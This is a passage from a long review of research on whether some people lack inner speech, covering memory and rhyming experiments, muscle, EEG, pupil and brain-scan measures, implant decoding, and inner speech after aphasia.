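Nedergaard and Lupyan also asked participants whether they had talked aloud during the tests. In the memory test, 13 of the 46 low scorers and 10 of the 47 high scorers said they had. Low scorers who talked aloud remembered about as many words as high scorers, and only those who kept quiet did worse. The rhyming test, in which nearly half of each group named the pictures aloud, showed the same pattern. Nedergaard and Lupyan conclude that speech improved performance, whether people spoke silently or aloud.

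Sang Hyun Kim, a doctoral student in Auckland who cannot imagine sounds, says that when he wants to think something over, he has to whisper it and feel his vocal cords working (Tricoles, 2025, *Scientists Explore Why Some People Can't Imagine Sounds*). He plays the trumpet, and hums a tune before playing it because he can't hear it in his head.

If talking aloud makes up the difference, low scorers who keep quiet are probably using less silent speech than high scorers. This is hard to reconcile with all of them being like Tom, whose brain silently rehearses the list as well as anyone's, so talking aloud should not help him catch up. But people who do not experience their silent speech may also be unable to use it deliberately. Tom's brain might instead convert each word to sound automatically, while he never thinks to go over the list because he does not know he can. His lack of awareness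 would then lead to less rehearsal and worse recall.

However, both groups had more trouble remembering similar-sounding words. Low scorers remembered 3.69 control words but only 3.02 similar-sounding ones, and high scorers remembered 4.19 and 3.43, a drop of 18 percent in each group. People who produced no silent speech should have lost little or nothing, so the low scorers, at least on average, seem to have stored written words by their sound.

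Low scorers also show no sign of remembering words by their spelling instead of their sound. A person who did so would have trouble with "rough, cough, through, dough, bough", which look alike. Low scorers recalled only 0.17 fewer words from that set than from the control words, while high scorers recalled 0.47 fewer.

Low scorers could use the sounds of words while using less silent speech. In the phonological loop, silently saying a word once puts its sound into a short-term store, and repeating it keeps it there. Someone who silently read each word but rarely went back over the list would confuse similar-sounding words like everyone else, but would forget more. Talking aloud would help them because they would hear each word, and heard words go straight into the store.

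The low scorers could also have been a mixture. If five or six of the 46 had no phonological similarity effect and the rest had the same effect as the high scorers, the group's average loss would be 0.67 words, which is what Nedergaard and Lupyan found. The margin of error on that loss is roughly 0.2 words either way, so the results would also fit a group in which a third of the people had no effect, but not one in which nobody stored words by sound.

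Both patterns are less certain than the main results. Testing either one means testing for an interaction, where one difference depends on another, and this takes many more people than a simple comparison of two groups. Nedergaard and Lupyan say their study could detect only medium to large differences between the groups and was even less able to detect interactions, which they say readers should interpret cautiously. The interaction between talking aloud and questionnaire score was statistically significant in the memory test (p = .031) and for both kinds of rhyming pair in the rhyming test (p = .028 and .025), but small studies that find a significant interaction tend to exaggerate its size. The phonological similarity effect did not differ significantly between the groups, but a small study could easily miss a real difference.

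Participants also chose whether to talk. The low scorers who talked may have been more determined, and might have done well anyway. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning half the participants to say the words aloud and the other half to keep quiet.

Nedergaard and Lupyan did not register their analyses in advance, and any of their four tests could have produced a positive result by chance. A common correction for running four tests divides the usual threshold of .05 by four, giving .0125. The recall result only just meets this threshold, the rhyming result meets it more comfortably, and none of the interactions with talking aloud meet it.

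### Whether the study shows that anyone has no inner speech

Nedergaard and Lupyan argue that people who report rarely or never experiencing inner speech "are not just confabulating". Lind accepts that low scorers did worse. But his objection, that this does not show that anyone lacks inner speech completely, also covers the earlier studies and anecdotes that Nedergaard and Lupyan cite. (His abstract also has the low scorers rhyming more slowly, which the original analysis does not support.)

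Lind is right that the experiments cannot show that anyone lacks inner speech, because they compare people who have less of it with people who have more. Nedergaard and Lupyan come close to accepting this. They acknowledge that many of their low scorers reported some inner speech, and say that researchers would need to screen a larger group to find people who report none. Only then could anyone tell whether having no inner speech has the same effects as having little, only stronger.

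Finding enough people with no inner speech would take a lot of screening. In a survey of 32,000 New Zealanders described by Tricoles, about 1 percent reported that they could not imagine hearing sounds. If a complete lack of inner speech were equally rare, a pool of 1,037 people would include about ten who lacked it, and researchers who wanted 46 would have to screen about 4,600.

The claim that some people have no inner speech therefore still depends on what people report. The experiments give a modest reason to take such reports seriously, since a score based entirely on people's descriptions of their own minds predicted how well they remembered and rhymed. But when describing their general habits, the same people might be roughly right about how much they talk to themselves and wrong about whether they ever do. Hurlburt's objection also applies, since a score can predict performance without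 accurately describing anyone's experience.

Participants' answers may also partly reflect their beliefs about people in general. Those who reported more inner speech also guessed that more people think in the form of a conversation with themselves, and that more people hear the words in their mind when they read. They did not guess that more people see vivid mental images, so the link was specific to words. Most likely they assumed that others were like them, but believing that everyone has an inner voice could also make people readier to report one.

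As Nedergaard and Lupyan acknowledge, even a perfect replication of the experiments would leave open whether low scorers have a different silent speech process or are less aware of what the same process produces. Their worse recall most naturally suggests a different process, but they had the usual trouble with similar sounds, which suggests that much of the process was intact.

Nedergaard and Lupyan do not appear to have published a reply to Lind, and no other group appears to have repeated their four experiments. Their 2023 conference paper, *Not Everyone Has an Inner Voice*, describes the same study. The closest work by others is *No clear evidence of a difference between individuals who self-report an absence* (Pounder, Eardley and colleagues, 2024), which found that people who say they cannot imagine sounds did not clearly differ from other people on tasks that call for imagining them.

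### Blocking silent speech in people who say they have none

A difference in scores between groups doesn't show what any one person's brain was doing. Articulatory suppression is more informative because it interferes with silent speech, which shows whether a person was depending on it, even without knowing. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* illustrates this with a study of color. Russian has separate basic words for light blue (*goluboy*) and dark blue (*siniy*), and Russian speakers have an advantage in telling two blues apart when the two have different names. The advantage disappears while they do a verbal task, so language was helping them, though they were presumably not choosing to name the colors to themselves.

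Koski could take a similar test. Suppose most people recall 4.2 words from a written list when nothing disturbs them, 3.9 while tapping a foot, and 2.9 while repeating "the". Tapping lowers recall by 0.3 words because they are doing two things at once. Repeating "the" lowers it by a further 1.0 word because it also stops them from using silent speech. If Koski also dropped from 4.2 to 2.9, he was probably using silent speech without knowing it. If he recalled 3.9 words both while tapping and while repeating "the", he was probably remembering the list some other way.

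The phonological similarity effect would make this more convincing. Suppose Koski found lists of similar-sounding written words harder to remember than other lists when he was quiet, but found both equally hard while repeating "the". Distraction alone would be a poor explanation, since it would be expected to make both kinds of list harder, not remove the difference between them. This pattern would be strong evidence that he silently converts written words into speech, but it would not show whether he experiences that speech.

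Researchers have started doing such tests, but with very few people. In the conference poster *Auditory Imagery and the Phonological Loop*, Schelp, Quigley-Tump and colleagues (2023) compared 6 people who reported anauralia with 30 other people. Similar-sounding words, longer words and articulatory suppression impaired memory to a similar degree in both groups, although the researchers had expected people who cannot imagine sounds to rely less on sound when remembering words. Nautilus' *People Who Can't Picture Sound in Their Minds* (2024) describes what may be an enlarged version of the same study, with ten people in each group, in which lists such as "cab, can, cad, cap" gave both groups similar trouble.

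Those four words also look alike, so a person who remembered only their spelling would mix them up too. This list alone therefore cannot show that people with anauralia stored the words by sound. The effect of suppression is better evidence, because repeating a word should interfere little with memory for spelling.

Schelp and her research supervisor, Anthony Lambert, gave Nautilus different explanations, and the memory results fit both. Schelp suggested that people with anauralia cannot imagine hearing sounds but can still remember sounds they have spoken, so they keep an inner voice. They may then experience silent speaking and lack only the imagined hearing. Jessie Donaldson, who has anauralia and whom Tricoles interviewed, says she can hear her own thoughts but cannot imagine anyone else's voice. Lambert suggested that the brains of people with anauralia represent sounds in the usual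 way, but below the level of consciousness. In that case, they would resemble Tom.

*Resistance to Articulatory Interference in Auditory Verbal Aphantasia*, a rhyming study by Pesci, Chauvin and colleagues, points the other way. Of its 53 participants, ten reported no inner voice with a sound to it, 14 a weak one and 29 a typical one. They judged rhymes while doing articulatory suppression, and again while tapping a foot. Suppression slowed all three groups, but it reduced accuracy more in the group with a typical inner voice than in the other two.

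Pesci and colleagues suggest that the ten people do produce inner speech, but that the process stops partway. In their account, the brain first works out what to say and in which words, including their sounds, and then plans the mouth movements. Most people's inner speech reaches the second stage, which gives it the feel and sound of a voice. In people who report no voice, it ends before that stage. They would still have enough information about sounds to judge a rhyme, and keeping the mouth busy through suppression would disrupt their inner speech less. This resembles Vicente and Martínez-Manrique's idea that wordless thoughts are unfinished inner speech.

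These ten people would fall between Nora and Tom. But the study is preliminary, and Pesci and colleagues are running a larger version with tighter checks on how well people do the second task. The checks matter because anyone who repeats the syllable slowly or irregularly can speak silently in the gaps. The group without an inner voice would look resistant to suppression if its members had been worse at repeating the syllable.

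The two sets of results may not conflict, because they concern different tasks. In a memory test, people have to keep five words in order for several seconds, and repeating them silently helps a lot. Judging a rhyme takes a second or two and requires the sounds of only two words. Someone might judge rhymes without planning any mouth movements, yet still rely on that planning to remember a list. The studies, with six or ten people each, are too small to show this.

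People can also remember words without silent speech, and someone who has lived without it for decades has probably had a lot of practice. In Schelp and colleagues' study, people with anauralia sometimes recalled "taxi" when the word had been "cab", a mistake people make when they remember a word's meaning but not its sound. Other people can use meaning too. People normally remember fewer long words than short ones because long words take longer to say silently, but *Length, lexicality, and articulatory suppression in immediate recall* (2005) reports that this effect disappears or even reverses under articulatory suppression. People then rely on vocabulary and meaning, and long words are easier to reconstruct from fragments. Someone who remembers only "ele" and "ant" can work out "elephant", but "c" and "t" could be "cat", "cut" or "cot". *Two Systems of Maintenance in Verbal Working Memory*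 describes a theory in which people can keep words in mind with either the phonological loop or a separate "executive loop", which does not depend on the words' sounds.

Such strategies can mislead researchers in both directions. If Koski recalled as much under suppression as while tapping his foot, he might have no silent speech, or he might have it but have remembered these lists by making up a story. If he did badly under suppression, he might have been using silent speech, or repeating "the" might have disrupted whatever he uses instead. *Language and Thought in the Motion Domain* illustrates this last possibility with driving. Talking on a hands-free phone can impair drivers as much as being drunk, so a verbal task evidently occupies more of the mind than silent speech alone.

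What people repeat therefore matters more than usual when they deny having inner speech. De Livio and colleagues reviewed 147 studies from the past decade and found that participants had repeated anything from "la" to "December" or "753", at various speeds, either aloud, in a whisper, by mouthing, or silently. Most researchers gave no reason for their choice. Repeating "December" might bring to mind winter or Christmas and so disturb someone who remembers the list by its meaning, while "la" is much less likely to. A three-digit number is also harder to keep in mind than a syllable. Silent repetition is unsuitable for Koski, who says he cannot do it, and researchers cannot check whether anyone is doing it. De Livio and colleagues recommend a second task that is as demanding as suppression but does not involve language, which is also the best protection against mistaking distraction for the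 loss of silent speech.

To learn more about cause and effect, Nedergaard and Lupyan propose interfering with inner speech or telling people to use it in specific ways. A researcher could ask low scorers to say each list silently to themselves before typing it. If their recall then rose to the level of the high scorers, that would suggest they can produce silent speech when asked, like Ines, who uses it a few times a month for phone numbers. Koski might not know how to follow this instruction, so the researcher could first have him whisper the list, then mouth it, and then do the same with his lips still.

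## Muscle, brain and pupil signals of silent speech

Koski could whisper a list of words, then mouth it, then keep his lips still, but nobody watching could tell whether he was still saying the words silently. Researchers have looked for signs of silent speech in facial muscles, the brain's electrical activity and blood flow, and pupil size. Like the memory tests, these signals do not depend on how a person understands the phrase "inner voice". But researchers developed nearly all of these measures by telling people to say something silently, which Koski says he cannot do.

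### Speech muscles

Muscle recordings of silent speech are based on the motor simulation view, which holds that silent speech is ordinary speech with the last step held back. Other imagined movements seem to work this way. When people imagine pressing a pedal with one foot, their spinal reflexes grow stronger, and imagining a more forceful press has a larger effect. The brain seems to prepare the movement and then block it incompletely. If the same is true of silent speech, a sensor on the skin should pick up slight activity in the lips or tongue. On the competing abstraction view, inner speech consists of words in an abstract form, with no signals sent to the mouth. Nalborczyk, Grandchamp and colleagues (2020), in *Can we decode phonetic features in inner speech using surface electromyography?*, suggest that both views could be right. Heavily condensed inner speech would involve only meaning,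 while fully expanded inner speech would include a simulation of the mouth movements.

Early recordings favored motor simulation. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, trace them to 1932, when Edmund Jacobson detected faint contractions in the lips and tongue while people silently counted or recited a poem. In 1974 McGuigan and Winstead found more activity in the lips than in the tongue when people silently rehearsed words such as "poppy", and the reverse for words such as "doll". Later researchers recorded speech muscle activity in people with schizophrenia while they heard voices, and in people who had been prompted to ruminate.

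Someone trying hard to follow an instruction may tense their whole face, so more lip muscle activity than at rest is weak evidence of inner speech. Comparing the lips with a muscle that has no role in speech, such as one in the forearm, helps. McGuigan and Winstead's kind of evidence is the most convincing, because general tension would not move from the lips to the tongue when the word changes from "poppy" to "doll". But the classic studies of this kind often had fewer than ten participants, most of them children, and muscle activity may weaken as people grow up and their inner speech becomes more fully internal.

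Nalborczyk and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 25 French-speaking women and modern sensors. The researchers made up ten nonsense words said with rounded lips, such as "mumu", and ten said with spread lips, such as "gigi". Sensors recorded a muscle in the lower lip, the cheek muscle that pulls the mouth into a smile, two muscles in the forehead and one in the forearm. The women said each word six times aloud and six times silently, and heard it six times. The researchers took their baseline from the last minute of an opening relaxation session, because people who are merely resting may talk to themselves.

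When the women spoke aloud, activity in the lower lip rose about 12 standard deviations above the baseline. It rose by about 1.3 when they spoke silently, but also by 1.1 when they only listened, and the forehead muscles also became more active. The researchers then trained a computer program to tell rounded from spread words using the four facial muscles. It was right 84.7 percent of the time for words spoken aloud and 47.2 percent for silent words, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The silent recordings seemed to separate the two kinds of word in only two of the 25 women. The researchers found those two by looking through plots afterwards, so the apparent separation could be chance. An error in processing the signals also led them to stop recruiting too early, which made the study less sensitive than they had planned.

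Another team has had much more success with a wearable device, which used seven sensors to identify silently spoken digits with a median accuracy of 92 percent. That team chose the number and position of the sensors to maximize accuracy, whereas Nalborczyk and colleagues put theirs over particular muscles to test a theory. The device's accuracy shows that the muscles around the mouth can carry information about silent words when the wearer cooperates. It does not show that they do so during ordinary thinking, and the wearers may have been making movements too small to see.

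If Koski memorized a list without moving, and his lips were more active for "poppy" and his tongue for "doll", that would be strong evidence that he silently prepares words, whatever he experiences. A blank recording would be weak evidence that he doesn't. If the method detects silent speech in only 2 of 25 people who produce it, a blank recording would lower the chance that Koski produces it from, say, 50 percent to about 48 percent. Pesci and colleagues would expect a blank recording anyway, because they propose that some people's inner speech stops before the brain plans any mouth movements.

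### Inner speaking-induced suppression

People's brains respond less to their own voice as they talk than to a recording of it. The usual explanation is that the brain uses a copy of its commands to the mouth to predict the sound, and responds less when the sound matches the prediction. Neuroscientists call this predictive signal a corollary discharge. If inner speech is speech without movement, it may produce the same prediction even though no sound follows.

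To test this, researchers can have a person silently say "ba" at the exact moment a recorded voice says "ba" or "bi". If silent speech produces a prediction of the sound, the brain should respond less to the matching syllable. This reduction is called inner speaking-induced suppression.

Whitford, Spencer and colleagues (2025), in *Gamma and Theta/Alpha-Band Oscillations in the Electroencephalogram*, looked for signals of silent speech in 129 Australian students, using scalp electrodes to record the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). On each trial a green line drifted across a screen for 3.75 seconds until it met a red line in the center. At that instant the students had to imagine moving their mouths to say a syllable, and a man's voice in their headphones said "ba" or "bi". The silent syllable was "ba" in some blocks of trials and "bi" in others, and in the rest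 the students only listened. The voice was equally likely to say either syllable, so the students could not know whether it would match theirs.

The researchers focused on the N1, a dip in voltage about a tenth of a second after a sound begins. It was 0.39 microvolts smaller when the silent and spoken syllables matched than when they differed, and 0.64 microvolts smaller than when the students only listened. Silently saying the wrong syllable made no reliable difference compared with listening. The effect therefore depended on which syllable the student silently said, not just on doing something at the right moment. The group had earlier found the same pattern in 42 other students.

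The effect varied widely from person to person. The published statistics imply that the average difference between matching and mismatching trials was only about 0.27 times as large as its typical variation across people. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 39 percent of the students had a larger N1 when the syllables matched, the reverse of the average effect, although presumably nearly all of them could speak silently. Much of this variation may be measurement noise, but one EEG session still cannot show whether a particular person silently said a syllable. A group could show the effect on average, but researchers would need to test roughly 110 people who deny having inner speech to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of this size.

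Patel, a critic of this work, suggested that expectation, rather than inner speech, might be the cause. Being about to say "ba" could make people expect to hear it, even though the instruction gives no information about what the voice will say, and the brain might respond less to a sound they expect.

In *Exploring the Mechanisms Underlying the Phenomenon of Inner Speaking-Induced Suppression*, Whitford, Godwin and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with 70 students in a nearly identical task. Each trial began with "ba", "bi" or "fo" on the screen. The students had to attend to and remember the syllable, but nobody asked them to say it silently. The lines then met as before, and the voice said "ba" or "bi", never "fo". In occasional checks, the students named the right syllable at least about 97 percent of the time, so they had evidently paid attention.

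This time the N1 did not differ reliably between conditions. If anything, it was slightly larger after a matching syllable than after "fo" (5.16 against 4.77 microvolts), the opposite of suppression. The researchers calculated a less than 1 in 1,000 chance that the matching syllable had lowered the N1 by at least half the 0.64-microvolt reduction they found in 2025.

Reading a syllable and keeping it in mind is therefore not enough to cause the effect. Silently producing the syllable seems to be necessary, which makes suppression a more credible sign of silent speech. Some of the students in 2025 may have imagined hearing "ba" instead of saying it, although they were told to imagine moving their mouths. Patel's idea might also still apply when a cue does predict the sound, which the researchers did not test.

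The control study also shows that the test can detect only silent speech timed to match the voice, which people have to be instructed to produce. The researchers acknowledge that the students may have silently repeated the syllable to remember it, but argue that this would not have affected the N1 because the repetitions would not have coincided exactly with the voice. If so, someone could repeat "ba" to themselves throughout the experiment without the test detecting it.

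The way the researchers selected data in 2025 is also a problem for anyone who wants to test Koski. After each trial, students rated from 1 to 5 how well they had followed the instruction, and the researchers discarded trials rated below 4. This makes sense for people who can judge their own inner speech, but it makes the choice of data depend on introspection. Koski would presumably rate every attempt as a failure, so the standard analysis would discard every trial.

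Researchers could instead keep the trials that people rate as failures. If a large group of people who said they had produced nothing still had a smaller N1 to the matching syllable, their brains would have prepared the syllable without their knowing, as the access explanation holds. After the 2026 study, it would be hard to attribute the smaller N1 to expectation. If the group's N1 did not differ, they might produce no silent speech, or they might have been unable to produce it on demand at an exact moment.

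A second brain wave, the P2, could in principle help distinguish Tom, who never experiences his silent speech, from someone who does. It comes slightly later than the N1, and in the 2025 study it was smaller only when the two syllables differed. Whitford and colleagues suggest that the N1 effect reflects an automatic, unconscious prediction, while the P2 effect may reflect a conscious recognition that the voice said something else. If so, Tom might show the N1 effect but not the P2 effect. Noticing a mismatch cannot alone explain the P2 effect, because students in the 2026 study could notice that the voice differed from the syllable on the screen, and their P2 did not change. But scientists still disagree about what the P2 reflects, so a missing P2 effect would be poor evidence that a person experienced no silent speech.

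EEG can also detect preparation before a silent syllable. *Neurophysiological evidence of motor preparation in inner speech* reports three experiments and describes a slow wave that builds up before the syllable. This wave differed from the one before listening, and people who spoke aloud showed the same pattern. This supports the idea that inner speech is a kind of action. No such wave appeared in the 2026 control study, where the students had nothing to produce.

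### Pupil size

Pupils widen when people become more alert or make a mental effort. If silent speech had its own effect on the pupil, researchers could test for it with only a camera. In *Dissociable pupil-linked arousal during overt and inner speech*, Kuwamizu, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) had Japanese students count aloud, count silently, or try to think of nothing for 45 seconds at a time, and measured how their pupil size changed relative to a rest period just before.

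The study included three experiments, with 23, 27 and 30 participants. In the first, people counted 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the second, they counted cats, balls or books in full phrases, which change the sound of some Japanese number words. In the third, they counted in steps of two, three or four.

| Task | Counting aloud | Counting silently | Trying to think of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 ... | Wider | Narrower | No reliable change |
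| "One cat, two cats" ... | Wider | No reliable change | Slightly narrower |
| Steps of 2, 3 or 4 | Wider | Wider | Slightly narrower |

Counting aloud always widened the pupils, and they were always smaller during silent counting than during counting aloud. Whether silent counting widened or narrowed them depended on the task, most likely because pupils widen with effort. Most adults can count 1, 2, 3 almost automatically, while adding four each time takes concentration. Kuwamizu and colleagues say that changes in pupil size alone cannot provide a readout of inner speech. If Koski's pupils widened while he counted in fours, this would show that he found it demanding, but not whether he used words, pictures of digits or something else.

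The check that participants were really counting may be more useful than the pupil data. Participants reported the last number they had reached, and those who got further aloud also got further silently (correlations of 0.85 to 0.92). With the phrases, they reached an average of 33.6 silently and 29.7 aloud, which fits other evidence that silent speech can be faster than talking. This is good evidence that they were counting, but someone could keep a similar pace by nodding or tapping a finger.

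### Instructed and spontaneous inner speech in the scanner

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which rises in a part of the brain a few seconds after that part becomes more active. When people are asked to talk to themselves silently, researchers often find more activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region that helps produce speech, and in the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare it.

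Cohen and Zhang tested whether the activity also varies with how loud the inner speech seems. Eight people in a scanner silently repeated a syllable such as "ba" once a second for 12 seconds, in either soft or loud inner speech. The supplementary motor area was more active for the loud syllables, in the same spot that was active when they spoke aloud. One part of the auditory cortex, which processes sound, was less active during loud inner speech than at rest.

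This is weak evidence. Cohen and Zhang found no significant effect with the kind of analysis that supports conclusions about people in general, so their result describes only these eight people. It also would not have survived correction for the many brain locations they tested. Effort could explain it too, since people may try harder when they have to be loud. If the result holds up, brain scans are a less promising test for people who deny having inner speech. People are most likely to overlook inner speech when it is faint, and faint inner speech would also leave the weakest trace.

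A bigger difficulty is that people in these studies speak silently because someone tells them to. Hurlburt, Alderson-Day and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Ecological Validity of Thinking on Demand*, compared this with spontaneous inner speech. Five people in a scanner saw prompts such as "to say 'elephant'" and were told to imagine doing each one for seven seconds. They then learned Hurlburt's beeper method over at least four days of ordinary life and returned for nine 25-minute scans with no task. Four beeps sounded during each scan. The participants took notes, and interviewers who had not seen the brain data questioned them immediately after the scan. *Inner experience in the scanner* had already tested the procedure on one volunteer, Lara, who reported inner speaking at 8 of her 36 beeps.

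The five participants gave 180 samples, and 52 of them (29 percent) included inner speaking. In many of these, it was only part of the experience. In one, a participant called Susan was seeing an image of her hand slipping out of her father's when she was about 13, feeling how he must have felt, and silently saying "it's natural, she's growing up". The researchers therefore also selected 20 samples in which three raters independently agreed that inner speaking was the main feature, and compared them with 85 in which they agreed it was absent.

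The researchers looked at two brain regions, the left inferior frontal gyrus and Heschl's gyrus, which is a fold of the auditory cortex that handles sound at an early stage.

| Kind of inner speech | Left inferior frontal gyrus | Heschl's gyrus |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed, compared with looking at a cross | More active (p = .04) | Less active (p = .04) |
| Spontaneous, all 52 samples | No reliable change (p = .86) | More active (p = .013) |
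| Spontaneous, 20 clearest samples compared with 85 without inner speech | No reliable change (p = .50) | More active (p = .004) |

In each of the five participants, Heschl's gyrus became less active during silent speech on request and more active during spontaneous silent speech. Hurlburt and colleagues suggest that the extra activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus may come from having to read, understand and obey a prompt. This region also helps to plan complex actions unrelated to speech.

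The study had only five participants, so it could easily have missed a change in the left inferior frontal gyrus during spontaneous inner speech. The instructed speech was also a single word, while spontaneous inner speech is often a sentence. However, Hurlburt and colleagues point out that other laboratories get similar results with whole sentences. The reversal in Heschl's gyrus is harder to dismiss because it occurred in every participant, but it needs to be replicated with more people.

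If it holds, it weakens two proposals for testing people who deny having inner speech. In one, Morin suggests in the Mount Royal University article looking for spontaneous activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus. But in Hurlburt's study, that region showed no reliable change even when people who have inner speech were using it. Activity there might mean that Koski was planning an action, and a lack of activity might not mean that Koski lacks inner speech.

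The other proposal is to use inner speaking-induced suppression. Instructed inner speech reduced activity in the auditory cortex in both imaging studies, which fits the smaller N1 in the EEG study. Spontaneous inner speech increased auditory cortex activity. The comparison between fMRI and EEG is loose, because fMRI records slow changes in a region and the N1 is a brief response to one sound. But suppression may occur only in deliberate inner speech, in which case it would reveal little about spontaneous inner speech.

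### Reading silent words from the brain

In decoding studies, researchers go further and try to identify the words themselves. They record a person's brain activity while the person says or imagines known words, train a computer program to recognize the pattern for each word, and then test the program on new recordings.

Decoding inner speech from outside the skull has worked poorly. For an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches*, Csaky (2023) collected many trials from a few people using EEG and magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields, but the attempts to decode inner speech mostly failed. Cohen and Zhang cite studies that told apart a few imagined words or phrases better than chance, but picking one of five rehearsed phrases is much easier than reading someone's thoughts.

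Electrodes inside the brain work much better. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people who had lost intelligible speech, one from a stroke and three from amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyzes the body. As part of a trial of devices that turn attempted speech into text, surgeons had implanted small grids of electrodes in the brain area that controls movement.

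One woman, known as T12, tried to say seven short words aloud and also imagined the movements of saying them. The program identified the word 98 percent of the time when she tried to speak and 73 percent when she only imagined the movements. Guessing would be right 14 percent of the time. Across the participants, silent words generally produced much the same pattern as attempted words, but weaker. Three participants also silently spoke whole sentences while the program turned them into text in real time. It got 14 to 33 percent of the words wrong when the sentences used only 50 different words, and 26 to 54 percent for the two people who tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words.

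Kunz and colleagues then looked for inner speech that participants had not been told to produce, because people with such implants may worry about a machine reading their private thoughts. T12 saw three arrows, such as up, right, up, remembered them, and moved a joystick in those directions. Nobody told her how to remember them. The researchers could decode each arrow in the sequence from activity in the mouth area of her brain better than chance. They could not do so when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she copied a line drawing that required similar movements, so the signal was unlikely to come from planning to move her hand. It grew stronger when they told her to remember the arrows in words rather than as a picture, and a program trained on her attempts to say the names of the directions could also decode it. A second participant, T16, showed a weaker effect, and only while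 she was making the movements.

In another task, T15 and T16 counted shapes of a certain color in a grid, again without any instruction to use words. The researchers had trained the program on silent sentences and restricted it to producing number words, so its output of numbers is not in itself evidence of counting. But the numbers tended to rise during each trial, and they did not when the researchers ran the same analysis on silent sentences. The participants were very probably counting to themselves in words.

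Free thought was much harder to decode. The program produced more words when participants thought about, for example, a favorite movie quotation than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. Kunz and colleagues chose not to publish the output because they could not tell whether it resembled what the participants were thinking.

The arrow and counting tasks are the closest researchers have come to detecting inner speech without asking people to produce or report it. They also reduce the calibration problem that makes other measures hard to use on Koski. A program trained only on attempted speech could read silent speech better than chance in the participants Kunz and colleagues tested. Someone who denies having inner speech could therefore train the program by talking aloud, which an observer can check, and then do a silent task such as remembering arrows.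 Researchers would not have to assume that the person can speak silently, or use a pattern from people who say they can.

Two limits would remain. First, the same brain area also responds when people hear or read words. For T16, the program identified words better when she listened to them (92 percent) than when she tried to say them (80 percent). A pattern for "up" could therefore come from an imagined sound or from silent speaking, although the arrow task involved no written or spoken words that could have produced the pattern directly. Second, finding the pattern in Koski would be strong evidence against the absence explanation, but it would not show whether he was like Tom or Priya.

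The method requires brain surgery, and only people with severe paralysis volunteer for these trials. There are so few of them that it may take years to find one who reports no inner speech.

### Ability and habit

Apart from the beeps in the scanner and the arrow, counting and free-thought tasks, the studies above measured what people can do when told to. A person who says they have no inner voice is usually describing what their mind normally does, which can differ. Hurlburt and colleagues mention elderly people whose spontaneous mental images are black and white but who produce color images on request. One of Cohen and Zhang's eight participants reported rarely having inner speech in daily life, yet nobody in the study had any difficulty repeating syllables silently in the scanner. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough warn that the inner speech people produce for an experiment may be quite unlike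 their spontaneous inner speech.

So if Koski did show suppression after an instruction to say "ba", he would have been wrong to say that he cannot speak silently, but he could still be right that he never does so in ordinary life. If he showed no suppression, he might still, like Tom, have silent speech that runs automatically but be unable to start it on command.

Instructed tests also assume that people follow the instructions. Hurlburt and colleagues doubt this even of people who sincerely say they did, because beginners with the beeper apply the idea of inner speech loosely. Such a person might picture an elephant when asked to say "elephant" silently, and believe they had followed the instruction.

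Using beeps in the scanner avoids the instruction, but researchers then need to compare moments when people report inner speech with moments when they don't. They couldn't make that comparison for a volunteer who reported no inner speech at any beep. They could look for the pattern they had found in other people, but five participants are too few to establish one.

Hurlburt and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they knew of no research on whether the brains of people who rarely or never speak silently respond differently. There still appears to be no published EEG or fMRI study of people who report having no inner speech, and none of the muscle, pupil or implant studies described here tested such a group.

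## Inner speech after brain damage

Some people lose their inner voice after a stroke, and others say they can then speak only in their heads. Most of them have aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, usually to the left half of the brain. About two million adults in the United States have aphasia. They may struggle to understand speech or build sentences, and nearly all have some trouble finding words. When they fail to name a picture, many insist that they know the word and can say it correctly in their heads.

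This claim is easier to check than most claims about inner speech because it concerns a particular word at a particular moment. A person who can silently say "bear" should be able to tell that it rhymes with "chair" and has one syllable, even if they cannot say it aloud. Researchers know what the picture shows, so they can mark the answers.

### Reports of a word in the head

In *Self-reported inner speech in aphasia is related to phonological retrieval* (2019), Fama, Snider and colleagues showed 120 pictures to 39 people who had had a left-hemisphere stroke, on average five years earlier. For each picture, the person reported whether they could say its name correctly in their head. They also judged silently whether the names of pictures rhymed, how many syllables a name had and what letter it began with. They then did the same tasks with words they heard. The difference between the scores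 showed how much worse they did when they had to find the words themselves.

People who reported more inner words lost less on all three tasks, even after the researchers controlled for spoken picture naming, single-word comprehension and years of education. Among people who named pictures aloud equally well, those who reported more inner words were slower at rapidly alternating speech sounds, which suggests that they found the word and then had trouble producing it. These are early results from an unfinished study, but they support the patients' claims.

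The same group had earlier followed two patients through therapy to relearn words. The patients' reports of inner words predicted which words they would relearn. The reports depended on what makes a word easy to find rather than easy to pronounce.

Stark, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested whether reports of inner speech predicted picture naming in 18 people, who each had nine therapy sessions on 30 words chosen for them. Before each attempt to name a picture, they said whether they had an inner word. The amount of inner speech they reported before therapy did not predict how well they named pictures afterwards, but they were more likely to succeed on attempts when they reported an inner word. So the reports were informative about individual attempts, though someone might say "yes" because they felt confident that a word was coming, without having heard or said anything silently.

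### Silent rhymes

Rhyming tests have given less support to patients' reports. Langland-Hassan, Faries and colleagues (2015), in *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia*, showed pairs of pictures, such as a box and some socks, to 11 people with aphasia and 12 others of similar age, who judged silently whether the names rhymed. Half of the 40 pairs did. The people with aphasia judged 54 percent correctly, little better than guessing, and the others judged 91 percent correctly. When the experimenter read pairs of words aloud, the same patients judged 87 percent correctly. One woman with aphasia named 55 of 60 objects aloud and judged 9 of 10 spoken pairs correctly, but only 21 of 40 silent ones.

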